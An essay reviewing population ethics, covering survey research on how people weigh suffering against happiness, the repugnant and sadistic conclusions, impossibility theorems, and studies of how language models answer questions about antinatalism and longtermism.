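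The answers about time within a life are odd. Participants had accepted that people in this world would consider their own lives better than nothing if they had slightly more happiness than suffering. Yet participants required about 60% happiness, on average, before they would call those lives positive. Caviola and colleagues are right that this is not a contradiction, because one can judge a life by a standard that the person living it rejects. But I suspect few people would tell a neighbour who is glad to be alive that the neighbour's life has too little happiness to be positive.

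Contestabile (2022) argues in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* that people give suffering extra weight because of how it feels, not because of a moral judgement, since they asked for about the same percentage of happiness within a life as across a population. But people would also give similar answers if they applied the same moral weight in both cases, and Study 1c found that they gave suffering extra weight even when the intensities were fixed.

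Contestabile then uses the weights to judge the actual world. In surveys from 2005 to 2011, people around the world rated their lives 5.3 on average, on a ladder from 0 to 10. If 5 is neutral and each step counts equally, happiness outweighs suffering. If the steps below 5 count for more, from 1.5 times as much at step 4 to 3 times as much at step 0, suffering makes up 58.6% of the weighted total. A uniform weight of just over 1.5 is also enough to make suffering outweigh happiness, so a weight that sounds modest could determine whether the human population has positive value. The result depends heavily on treating 5 as neutral, though, and the philosopher William MacAskill has argued that lives become worth living at about step 1 or 2. And if Contestabile is right that the extra weight lies in how suffering feels, people may already have taken it into account when they rated their own lives.

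### The button that creates a world

Before the main experiments, Caviola and colleagues ran pilot studies with other wordings. In one, 172 people imagined a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. They said how many happy people it would take for them to push it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each suffering one. In the format of Study 1a, that would be an answer of 99%.

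Participants reacted even more strongly in an earlier pilot by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman. Pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 participants refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people receiving pleasure would change their minds.

Unlike judging a world, pressing the button to create one makes a person responsible for ten people's misery, and nobody can complain if they don't press it. Many people who think a world is good on balance may still refuse to cause the suffering in it. Contestabile doubts that a moral rule against doing harm explains the result, because participants did let 1,000 happy people outweigh 10 suffering ones. This isn't a strong reply, since many people accept exceptions to rules against harm when enough is at stake. Contestabile's other suggestion,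 that responsibility makes people imagine the suffering more vividly, is plausible but untested.

The button question also differs from Study 1a in ways unrelated to creation. It describes people as "generally" happy or suffering instead of extremely so. Respondents can also give a number with no upper limit, and someone who starts from 10 and wants "a lot more" may well think of 1,000. In Study 1a, an equally demanding person had to enter 99 as a percentage. Althaus reports that another pilot, with what he calls a "multiplier framing", produced a median ratio of 8.5, compared with 3 to 4 under the usual wording.

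Another of these pilots comes closer to isolating how people judge creating someone. The researchers asked 101 people to rate using a machine that creates a person, on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Creating a happy person scored 4.4, barely above the midpoint of 4, and creating an unhappy person scored 1.4. Other participants rated preventing a person's creation, which scored 3.1 when the person would have been happy and 5.5 when they would have been unhappy.

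Ratings for the unhappy person were 6.5 times as far from the midpoint as ratings for the happy person when the question was about creating them, but only 1.7 times as far when it was about preventing them. Althaus attributes the large asymmetry to the magical machine or the button, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from any one wording. In the earlier essay *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, which proposes surveys of this kind, he expected the ratios to change if "creating" were replaced with "preserving".

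Vinding cites the button pilot as part of the evidence that ordinary people support substantial asymmetries, and criticizes MacAskill for reporting only the symmetric result about adding one person. The criticism is fair, but the button figure comes from a small pilot that changed several things at once, so 100 to 1 is a poor estimate of the weight people put on suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* suggests that the ratio might be even higher with larger populations, though nobody has tested this.

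In a survey of 99 people mentioned in the same essay, about 45% said that no number of additional happy years in their own lives would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. Taken at face value, their answers imply that they place unlimited weight on extreme suffering. Yet most people will drive to a party, accepting a small risk of an agonizing crash for an evening's fun.

### The question nobody reversed

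Stijn Bruers thinks even the more modest weights from Studies 1a to 1c may come from how the question was worded. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) praises the research but says it leaves out one possible explanation for its conflicting results. In passages that Reinstein quotes, Bruers notes that the researchers asked what would make a world "overall positive" but never what would make it "overall negative".

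The direction of the question matters if people want a clear margin before they call a world positive or negative. A participant, Dana, might give happiness and suffering equal weight but think that a world split 52 to 48 is too close to call. Dana might require 62% of people to be happy before calling the world positive. If the question were reversed, Dana would require 62% to be unhappy before calling it negative. Dana would call a world where between 38% and 62% of people are happy neither positive nor negative.

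Another participant, Lee, wants no margin but gives suffering a weight of about 1.6. Lee also says that 62% of people must be happy for the world to be positive. But if asked the reversed question, Lee would call the world negative once more than 38% were unhappy. Studies 1a to 1c can't distinguish Dana's view from Lee's.

We can use both answers together to separate the margin from the weight. If we express each answer as a percentage of happy people, happiness and suffering balance at the point halfway between them, assuming the person wants the same margin on both sides. Dana's answers are 62% and 38%, which puts the balance at 50% and the weight at 1. Lee's are both 62%, so the weight is 62 divided by 38, or about 1.6. A third person who answered 62% and 50% would have a balance point of 56% and a weight of about 1.3, and would also want a margin. The same calculation could help fit a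 weight to a chat model's answers.

People who have just written "62" may write it again out of habit when asked the reversed question, so it would be best to give the two questions to separate groups and ask a third group both, in random order. The word "negative" might also bring misery to mind and shift the answers by itself.

There is some reason to expect people to ask for a margin, meaning more than a bare surplus of happiness. Participants in Study 1b seemed to want a comfortable majority of happy people almost regardless of intensity, even when the unhappy people were barely unhappy and the happy ones were in bliss. A habit of asking for a safe majority can explain that more easily than a weight on suffering can. But the question explains "positive" as better to exist than not, which should discourage people from asking for a margin. Many people in Study 1c also wanted no margin and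 answered 51%, and the ratings of the creation machine were lopsided although they involved no cut-off between positive and negative worlds.

Bruers also thinks a framing effect could remove the conflict with Studies 2a and 2b, in which people judged adding a happy person to be about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. The conflict would disappear if participants answering the reversed question put the balance near 50%. They would then be weighing happiness and suffering equally in both sets of studies, and the extra happiness in Studies 1a to 1c would be the margin they wanted before judging a whole world. They wouldn't need that margin to judge that adding one happy person is an improvement.

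If the balance stayed near 62%, it would still conflict with the ratings in Studies 2a and 2b. With a weight of 1.6, adding an unhappy person should make a world worse by 1.6 times as much as adding an equally happy person makes it better, but the ratings show no such difference. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge the final state of a population differently from a change to it. People who do this aren't necessarily confused, but no single value of *w* will predict both kinds of answer.

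## More people or better lives

The weight given to suffering does not matter when everyone is happy, but happy populations can still be hard to compare. Suppose one of two civilizations will come into existence. The smaller would have 1,000 people at welfare level 100, the greatest bliss imaginable, and the larger would have 100,000 people at level 50. The larger would have fifty times as much total happiness, but each person in it would be half as happy.

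### Four formulas

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give formulas for the leading views. If *n* is the number of people and *a* is their average welfare, the value of a population is

- *n* × *a* on the total view
- *a* on the average view
- *n* × (*a* − *c*) on the critical-level view
- *a* × *g*(*n*) on the variable-value view

The critical level *c* is the welfare level at which adding a person leaves the value of the population unchanged. It is usually positive, and setting it to zero gives the total view. In the variable-value formula, *g*(*n*) rises by less with each extra person and never passes a ceiling. The variable-value view can behave almost like the total view when few people exist, and it behaves almost like the average view when a great many do.

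The total view goes back to classical utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended it in 2014. Philosophers discuss the average view far more often than they hold it, though the economist John Harsanyi and the ecologist Garrett Hardin defended it. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have defended critical levels. The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced variable-value views in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a version in 1989.

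We need to choose numbers for the critical-level and variable-value formulas before we can apply them to our two civilizations. The table below uses critical levels of 20 and 60. For *g*(*n*), it uses *K* × *n* / (*n* + *K*), a simple function that levels off at *K*, with *K* set to 500 and 10,000.

| View | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 people at 50 | Better civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | Larger |
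| Average | 100 | 50 | Smaller |
| Critical-level, *c* = 20 | 80,000 | 3,000,000 | Larger |
| Critical-level, *c* = 60 | 40,000 | −1,000,000 | Smaller |
| Variable-value, *K* = 500 | 33,333 | 24,876 | Smaller |
| Variable-value, *K* = 10,000 | 90,909 | 454,545 | Larger |

The critical-level view favours the larger civilization if the critical level is below about 49.5, and this variable-value view favours it if the ceiling is above about 1,020. Picking the larger civilization therefore rules out only the average view, and picking the smaller rules out only the total view.

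How the average view ranks the two civilizations depends on who else exists, an odd feature that the table doesn't show. Suppose 2,000 other people live at level 20 on a distant planet, whichever civilization comes into existence. The average across everybody would then be 46.7 with the smaller civilization and 49.4 with the larger, so the average view now ranks the larger higher. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the number of unaffected people grows, average and variable-value views come to rank outcomes as a critical-level view does, with the critical level set at the average welfare of those people. Tarsney and Thomas think this matters in practice because so many people and animals have already lived.

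### Parfit's route to the repugnant conclusion

On the total view, a civilization at level 1 instead of level 50 would still be better than 1,000 people in perfect bliss, provided it had more than 100,000 members. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

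Rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid this conclusion, because Parfit found an argument for it that doesn't rely on totals. The argument compares four worlds, which we can illustrate with numbers.

1. World A has 1,000 people at level 100.
2. World A+ has the same people at the same level, plus 1,000 others at level 50. The two groups never meet, and neither has done the other any injustice. A+ seems no worse than A, since nobody in A has lost anything and the extra people have lives well worth living.
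3. In world B−, both groups live at level 80. Compared with A+, total welfare rises from 150,000 to 160,000, the average rises from 75 to 80, and the inequality disappears. B− seems better than A+.
4. World B is B− with the two groups merged into a single population of 2,000. Merging them makes nobody better or worse off, so B is as good as B−.

It follows that B is better than A. We can then treat B as the starting point, add 2,000 people at level 40, level everyone out at 64, and repeat. Each round doubles the population and lowers the welfare level by a fifth. After 21 rounds there are about 2.1 billion people at level 0.92, and according to the argument this world is better than A. The same reasoning applies if we start with ten billion people.

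A person could object, as Temkin does, that "better than" is not transitive. Someone who accepts Rabinowicz's version of neutrality could instead say that A and A+ are incommensurate. A+ would then be neither worse than A nor at least as good, so an improvement on A+ need not be better than A.

The average view rejects the move to A+ because it lowers the average from 100 to 75. With a critical level of 20, the first five rounds are all improvements, but additions make things worse from the sixth round, when the newcomers would live at about level 16. A variable-value view with a ceiling of 500 counts the first A+ as worse than A. With a ceiling of 10,000, it counts each addition as an improvement until the fifth round, when the population would grow from 16,000 to 32,000.

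These formulas rule out the repugnant conclusion itself. The average of a population at level 1 is 1, however many people it has. If the critical level is 20, each of those lives counts as −19, so adding more of them lowers the total. On the variable-value view with a ceiling of 10,000, a population at level 1 is never worth more than 10,000, while the 1,000 blissful people are worth 90,909.

### The price of stopping

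If A+ is worse than A, then adding people who have good lives and harm nobody can make a world worse. Adding many happy people may then be worse than adding a few miserable ones. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives an example for the average view. Ten people live at level 10. Adding 100 people at level 1 would lower the average to 1.8, while adding one person at level −1 would lower it only to 9. The average view therefore favours adding the person with the bad life. It also implies that adding an eleventh person in slightly milder agony would improve a world of ten people in agony.

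A positive critical level has the same sort of result. If the critical level is 20, each person added at level 10 lowers the value of the world by 10, so adding a hundred of them lowers it by 1,000. Adding one person whose whole life is torture, at −100, lowers it by only 120. A world of 1,000 torture victims therefore has a value of −120,000 and ranks above a world of 20,000 people at level 10, which has a value of −200,000, even though everyone in the second world has a life worth living. Tarsney and Thomas mention an extreme form of this problem, the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, as arguably a greater drawback than the repugnant conclusion that critical levels were supposed to avoid.

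Changing the critical level replaces one problem with another. If the level is very low, a large enough population living just above it is better than any number of blissful people, a conclusion hardly less repugnant than Parfit's. If it is high, say 60, a world with one person at level 60 is better than a world with a billion people at level 59.

Variable-value views imply the sadistic conclusion once the population is large. With a ceiling of 10,000 and a million people at level 100, adding another million at level 1 would cut the value of the world almost in half, while adding one torture victim would hardly change it.

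### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Defenders of each view have tried to repair it, but a theorem Ng proved in 1989 sets one limit on what repairs can do. As Spears and Budolfson (2021) summarize it in *Repugnant conclusions*, any plausible ranking must either imply the repugnant conclusion or violate one of two conditions. One is that adding people with good lives doesn't make a population worse. The other favours equality when total wellbeing is also higher. These are the principles behind Parfit's steps to A+ and to B−, so the theorem shows that choosing different numbers can't fix his argument.

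Defenders of averages and critical levels can live with Ng's theorem, since they already deny that adding good lives never makes things worse. In 2000 Arrhenius proved a theorem that does not rely on that principle. It concerns rankings based only on people's welfare, and asks them to satisfy three conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the happier population is better.
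- If adding some people who are worse off than the existing population makes things worse, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad.
- If a group of newcomers is large enough, it is at least as good for all but one to have very happy lives and one to have a slightly bad life as for all of them to have barely good lives.

Arrhenius proved that every ranking that satisfies these conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications: the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

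This rules out Parfit's Theory X, at least if it was supposed to satisfy all of these intuitions and rank populations by welfare alone. It doesn't show which intuition to give up. A defender of the total view can accept both the theorem and the repugnant conclusion.

Sakamoto shows that a ranking can nevertheless avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion while meeting standard requirements in economics. It treats everyone alike, counts any gain that leaves nobody worse off as an improvement, and never counts a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as a loss, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. The ranking adds two quantities. One grows with total welfare but has a ceiling, so barely good lives can't outrank very good ones through numbers alone. The other is roughly the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the *n*th root of the product of *n* welfare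 levels). It is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below, so adding miserable people can never rank above adding happy ones.

The drop to zero also has a drawback. Suppose trillions of people live across a galaxy, all at level 100, and the quantity with a ceiling can't exceed 10. Their world is worth nearly 110. If one more person is born with a neutral life, the geometric mean falls to zero and the world is worth at most 10. A world containing only one person, at level 11, would then be better than this whole galaxy.

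Sakamoto considers this unacceptable, and a second construction is little better. It compares populations by their suffering first and uses happiness only to break ties, so the suffering of one slightly miserable person can outweigh any gain to happy people. Slightly stronger versions of the two conditions bring back the impossibility. The proposal is useful mainly because it shows what we would have to accept to avoid that impossibility.

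### Whether a theory has to avoid it

In Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues' *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists, including Broome, Greaves and Ng, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They do not endorse the total view or the repugnant conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. They also agree that the difficulty of avoiding it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.

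The signatories disagree about why this is so. Some distrust the intuition because nobody can picture many billions of people, and because it is hard not to imagine being one of them and prefer the world where one's own life would be better. People may also imagine lives "barely worth living" as bad, as with the muzak and potatoes. Other signatories say that populations have limits in practice, so a theory that implies the repugnant conclusion may never recommend anything repugnant. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a definite meaning before one has chosen a theory.

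Each signatory accepts at least one argument of this kind, but some reject arguments that others rely on, so the length of the list adds less support than it might seem. The argument about huge numbers, for example, can't fully explain why people object to the conclusion. Sakamoto illustrates the conclusion by comparing ten people at level 10 with 101 people at level 1, and anyone who still finds the result objectionable can't be reacting to huge numbers.

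Late in life, Parfit came to think it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments only because their conclusions were implausible, though he still hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

Spears and Budolfson go further and argue that no leading theory avoids the repugnant conclusion. Earlier definitions compare two populations with nobody else around, but any real choice leaves some people unaffected, if only the dead. Suppose ten people live at level −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at level 9 or 10,000 people at a millionth of a point above zero. The total view favours adding the ten happy people. The average view favours adding the 10,000, because they dilute the misery more, raising the average to about −0.01, while the ten happy people raise it only to −0.5.

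Their main theorem covers rankings that treat everyone alike and meet two further conditions. First, as the rest of the population grows, a small group's welfare must have less and less effect on the equivalent equal level of welfare, which is the level that would make the population equally good if everyone had it. Second, the rankings must meet one of two weak conditions on populations in which everyone is equally well off, such as that a larger population is better than a smaller one if its members are also happier and all the lives are good. All such rankings imply that, with a suitable background population, it can be better to add any number of terrible lives along with enough barely good ones than to add any number of wonderful lives. The theorem applies to the total, average and variable-value views.

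A positive critical level does not. If the critical level is 20, a population of 100,000 people at level 10 is worse than one of ten people at level 9, which violates the condition in parentheses. Spears and Budolfson therefore widen their definition again, so that the tiny benefits can go to people who would exist anyway. They know of no ranking defended in population economics that avoids this wider version, and they infer that the repugnant conclusion can't help us choose between theories.

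The argument works well against people who adopt the average view to avoid repugnant conclusions. But these cases may not all be repugnant for the same reason. In Parfit's case, a vast number of tiny goods add up to more than a smaller number of great ones. The average view favors adding the 10,000 newcomers because they make miserable people a smaller fraction of the whole, which is objectionable in a different way. Sakamoto doubts that the version with unaffected people is counterintuitive at all. The final widening makes the result nearly universal, but also turns it into the older problem of whether enough tiny benefits can outweigh great harms, which arises even when the number of people is fixed.

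### How people weigh size against happiness

Philosophers argue about the repugnant conclusion partly because they expect most people to find it repugnant. *Making people happy or making happy people?* (Spears, 2017) was an early test of how ordinary people weigh the number of people against their quality of life. In three of its experiments, participants chose between smaller populations with higher average incomes and larger ones with lower average incomes. Both size and income counted in a population's favour.

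In another study, people ranked six populations that had either ten billion members or "many more", with bad, good or excellent lives. When the lives were excellent, 46% thought the larger population was better, and when they were good, 35% did. When the lives were bad, 69% thought the smaller population was better. The average view requires indifference to size when the quality of life is the same, but only 12% were indifferent. Caviola and colleagues point out that "many more" is vague and that some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments.

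They tried to remove such worries in their own Study 3a, in which 789 Americans compared pairs of civilizations that would last for millions of years. One was ten times as large as the other, and everyone in both was equally well off. They told participants that the civilizations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with overpopulation, and excluded people who didn't accept this. Half of the participants judged happy civilizations and half unhappy ones, then everyone judged neutral ones. On the scale below, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilization, 4 is no preference, and 7 is a strong preference for the larger.

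| Lives in both civilizations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilization was 1.5 million. For an unhappy civilization it was 100, which is puzzling because the obvious answer is zero.

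The neutral row suggests that people simply dislike enormous civilizations. Subtracting that row from the happy row leaves increases of 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 points, so happiness still counted slightly in favour of the larger civilization even at ten billion. Subtracting it from the unhappy row gives −1.61, −1.42 and −1.16, so the apparent increase in concern about suffering at larger sizes disappears. Even after this rough correction, suffering moved the ratings three to five times as much as happiness did.

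Study 3b held total welfare fixed instead. The 825 participants compared, for example, 4,000 people at level 60 with 6,000 people at level 40, each totaling 240,000. A rating of 1 meant a strong preference for the smaller, happier civilization. The mean was 2.35, and nearly the same for millions (2.23) and billions (2.25). Other participants compared 4,000 people at −60 with 6,000 at −40 and preferred the larger civilization with the milder suffering. Their mean was 2.34, where 1 was the strongest preference for the milder suffering.

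The preference for 4,000 happy people fits the average view, the variable-value view and any critical-level view with a positive threshold. But when the lives were miserable, participants preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60. A positive critical level favours the 4,000, because it counts each extra miserable person as worse than their suffering alone.

### Did they understand the totals?

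Participants in Study 3b may not have noticed that the totals were equal. After they had chosen, the researchers asked them to compare and calculate the totals for one of the pairs. Only 47% said the totals were the same. About 35% of those who had judged happy civilizations calculated the total correctly, as did about 25% of those who had judged unhappy ones. More than a third of each group gave 60 and 40 as the totals, which are the levels of a single person. But at least 85% calculated the averages correctly.

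Caviola and colleagues reply that the pattern remained the same when they excluded anyone who got one of these questions wrong. This is good evidence that poor arithmetic does not fully explain the preference for higher averages. But the people left were a minority who were unusually comfortable with numbers, and they did the sums after making their choices, so they may not have thought about the totals when choosing. The errors also suggest that "total happiness" means little to most people. Participants who read the question as asking how happy people are haven't considered the total, so their answers don't show that they find it unimportant.

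Study 3c tested whether thinking harder changes people's answers. Some of the 461 participants were told to follow their gut reaction, and others to think long and hard and not to trust their first reaction blindly. Participants then either compared 1,000 people at level 100 with five larger civilizations, including the 100,000 people at level 50 from the start of this section, or made the same comparisons with negative levels. In the table, answers below 4 favour the civilization with the better average, and answers above 4 favour the one with the better total.

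| Alternative to 1,000 people at 100 (or −100) | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 (or −90) | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at 70 (or −70) | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at 50 (or −50) | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at 50 (or −50) | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at 50 (or −50) | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

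People would give up only a limited amount of happiness per person for a much larger population. They favoured 100,000 people at level 90 over 1,000 happier people, and were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 were at level 70. At level 50 they favoured the 1,000, and raising the larger population to a billion barely changed their answers. Caviola and colleagues infer that people may want average happiness to reach a certain minimum, however many extra people there are. They didn't test lives near zero, but someone who turns down a billion people at level 50 would presumably also turn down a billion at level 1.

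The variable-value view with a ceiling of 500 from the first table matches the answers about happy populations well. It ranks 100,000 people at 90 above the 1,000 blissful people, 100,000 at 70 about equal to them, and even a billion at 50 below them. To match these answers, a critical-level view would need a threshold near 70, which would imply that adding people at 60, more than halfway to perfect bliss, makes the world worse. However, the answers are group averages, so they could come from a mixture of people who care only about totals and people who care only about averages.

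Participants may also have taken "level 50" to mean a worse life than intended. The researchers excluded 159 people who misunderstood level 0, including 96 who thought it meant extreme unhappiness and so may have seen 50 as a neutral life. Including the excluded participants didn't change the pattern, but even people who passed the check may have read 50 out of 100 as a mediocre score.

Reflection moved every mean in the table towards totals. The researchers suggest that averages come more easily because they are printed in the question, while totals require multiplication. Participants in an earlier experiment showed a similar habit when they preferred saving 225 out of 300 people to saving 230 out of 900. But the effect of reflection was small, and telling people to distrust their first reaction may push them away from it, whatever it is. At level 50, participants still preferred the smaller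 happy civilization after reflecting.

### More suffering, better average

Study 3d came closest to Parfit's step from A to A+. Its 482 participants compared a civilization of 1,000 people at level 100 with one of 2,000, half at level 100 and half at level 10, 50 or 90. The two halves lived too far apart ever to meet. In the unhappy version, every level was negative. Answers below 4 again favour the civilization with the better average.

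| Level of the other 1,000 people | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (or −10) | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| 50 (or −50) | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| 90 (or −90) | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

Participants tended to think that adding happy people made the civilization worse unless the added lives were almost as blissful as the rest. Anyone who rejects the first step of Parfit's argument must hold this view. It weakened after reflection, with the mean rating across the three comparisons rising from 3.33 to 3.91, just short of indifference.

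The answers about unhappy people are much stranger. Participants preferred 2,000 people in misery to 1,000, even when the additional people lived at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable. They had all accepted beforehand that lives below zero are not worth living. Reflection moved the overall mean only from 2.73 to 3.03, which was not statistically significant on its own. The variable-value view with a ceiling of 500 also favours adding people at −10 or −50 here, but not at −90.

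Caviola and colleagues describe these answers as akin to the sadistic conclusion. Strictly, that conclusion is about adding unhappy people instead of happy ones, and participants in Study 3d did not have that choice. They approved of another awkward result of the average view, that adding an eleventh sufferer to a world of ten improves it if the new person suffers a little less than the others.

Few of them seem to hold the average view as a principle. Across the happy and unhappy versions, 40% gave the most extreme answer in favour of the better average when the other people were at 10 or −10, but only 17% did when they were at 90 or −90. Participants then rated how good or bad it is for unhappy people to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average. The mean answer was 3.31, on a scale where 1 is very bad and 4 is neither good nor bad. In the unhappy group, 35%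 of participants favoured the better average in the comparisons but then gave an answer to this question that fits the total view. These answers agree with Studies 2a and 2b, where people thought that adding an unhappy person made a world worse.

The most likely explanation is that many participants didn't see the comparisons as being about adding anyone. The question described two separate civilizations, one where everyone was in extreme agony and one where half the people suffered less. Someone who imagines being born at random into one of them has a good reason to choose the second. It would help to repeat the study with an added sentence saying that the same 1,000 people suffer at −100 in both cases and that the other 1,000 could simply never be born.

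## What language models have answered so far

Researchers have put cases like these to several thousand people, but no published study seems to have asked current language models whether the happy child's birth would make the world better, or how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. The nearest evidence comes from a few informal polls and from studies of related questions, such as whether future generations deserve as much attention as people alive today.

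### Polls on whether it is wrong to create people

The software company Opper runs a website where users can ask several models the same question. In Opper's *Is David Banatar correct about anti-natalism?* (the user misspelled Benatar's name), four models debated antinatalism, the view that people should not have children. None of them endorsed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro called Benatar's position incorrect, while GPT-5.4 said only that Benatar was not "decisively correct". All four models saw the others' replies before giving their final answers, and all reported that they hadn't changed their minds.

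Rejecting Benatar's antinatalism rules out very few other views in population ethics. The total, average and critical-level views all imply that some births are good, and even defenders of the asymmetry usually want to allow a couple to have a happy child.

The models' objections are more informative than their verdicts, but they conflict. Grok 4.20 objected that Benatar risked a "category error" by comparing a state that contains a person with one that doesn't. Opper's *子供を生むことは責任や痛みを一方的に強制する行為であり、悪である* asks whether having children is evil because it forces responsibility and pain on them. All six models answered that it is not, and one of them, Sonar Pro, wrote that "children benefit from existence". If Grok's objection is right, Sonar Pro's claim is also mistaken, because it relies on the same comparison. Accepting Grok's objection could easily lead someone to be neutral about the birth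 of a happy child, while Sonar Pro's claim gives a reason to welcome it for the child's sake.

Counting votes can mislead badly. When a user asked 50 models whether humanity should never have been born, in Opper's *人類は生まれるべきではなかった。是か非か*, all 47 votes were "No". But the model Codestral explained its "No" by arguing that creating beings who can suffer is ethically questionable, so it may have meant that humanity should not have been born. In Opper's *should the human race be eliminated?*, four of six models voted "Obviously". GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both voted that way, said they rejected the idea, and GPT-5.4 explained that it had picked the less extreme of two harmful options. (Five of six models chose the vast population with lives barely worth living in Opper's *Should we choose World Z over World A?*, but the question had told them to maximize total happiness.)

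Claude Opus 4 wrote that the "remarkable convergence" in the Benatar debate reinforced its confidence, but the convergence should have raised its confidence only slightly. The four models probably learned from many of the same books and articles, including the same criticisms of Benatar, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had worked through the argument separately.

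### Sixteen questions about the future

The fullest evidence comes from *Story Imprinting* (Cocola and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a chat model picks up the opinions of human characters in stories. One test used opinions about the long-term future, so the researchers measured what models said on the subject before and after training. They used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and Kimi-K2.6, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

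The experiment contrasts two positions. The future-focused one, often called longtermism, gives people born centuries from now the same moral weight as anyone living, and treats protecting civilization from long-term dangers as one of the most important things we can do. On the present-focused one, people alive now come first, because we know how to help with poverty and disease, while forecasts about the distant future are too unreliable to guide us.

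Cocola and colleagues wrote 16 open questions that name both sides and ask the model to choose. One asks whether reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent collapse, should be among this generation's highest priorities. Several discourage diplomacy, for instance by asking for an "honest take, not a both-sides answer". The researchers collected 100 answers to each question from each model, and GPT-4.1 then acted as a judge and gave every answer one of five labels:

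- future-focused
- present-focused
- mixed, for answers that present both sides without choosing, combine them, or decline to pick one while still discussing the subject
- refusal, for answers that decline to express a view, for example because the model says it has no personal beliefs
- unclear

A second model, GPT-5.6-terra, agreed almost perfectly with these labels, so the results don't depend on GPT-4.1 grading its own answers. Some labels are still debatable. For example, one question is whether concern for the long term inevitably leaves too little attention for present injustice, or whether a serious ethical framework can hold both concerns. A model that answers "it can hold both" has taken one of the two sides, but a judge could also reasonably call the answer mixed.

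Before any extra training, 25.2% of GPT-4.1's answers and 23.3% of Kimi-K2.6's were future-focused. Another 74.3% of GPT-4.1's answers were either present-focused or mixed, and the remaining 0.5% were refusals or unclear. A large share were mixed answers, which gave some support to both sides, so present-focused answers made up less than three quarters of the total.

### How little of this is population ethics

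Cocola and colleagues describe the two positions as belonging to population ethics, but only about three of the 16 questions concern the subject as philosophers usually understand it. One asks whether future people's welfare counts as much as that of people alive now. Another asks whether the difference between actual and merely possible people matters morally. The third asks whether ethics is fundamentally about benefiting and harming particular individuals or about producing the best overall outcomes, which is close to asking whether the model accepts a person-affecting view.

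The others are about careers, donations, forecasting, democratic legitimacy, tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and whether longtermism is a philosophical advance or a movement with parochial priorities. A philosopher who holds the total view but thinks forecasts beyond fifty years are guesswork would give present-focused answers to many of these. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might give future-focused answers because they fear the future will contain much misery.

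The published percentages combine all 16 questions, so they don't show how often a model sides with future people in principle, which three of the questions test. GPT-4.1's overall figure of 25.2% is consistent with giving future-focused answers to those three every time and to the other thirteen 8% of the time, or with never giving them to the three and giving them to the others 31% of the time.

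Even the three relevant questions aren't about whether creating a happy person is good. Someone can think that people in 2300 will matter as much as we do, and that we must not leave them a ruined planet, and still think it would be no loss if there were fewer of them. The people to be made happy in Narveson's slogan need not be alive already. Someone with this view would count as future-focused on a question about how much future people's welfare matters, even though they are neutral about making happy people.

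### Choosing between charities

The second test had 24 pairs of fictional charities. In each pair, one charity addressed a large or long-term risk and the other an immediate need. For example, the Asteroid Detection Alliance was paired with a fund for cleft palate surgery, and the Seed Vault Endowment with a fund that helps disabled people get around. The prompt instructed the model to pick the charity that deserved a donation and reply with a single letter.

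Cocola and colleagues recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes any general preference for "A" or "B". Before extra training, the probability of choosing the future-focused charity was 16.3% for GPT-4.1 and 13.1% for Kimi-K2.6.

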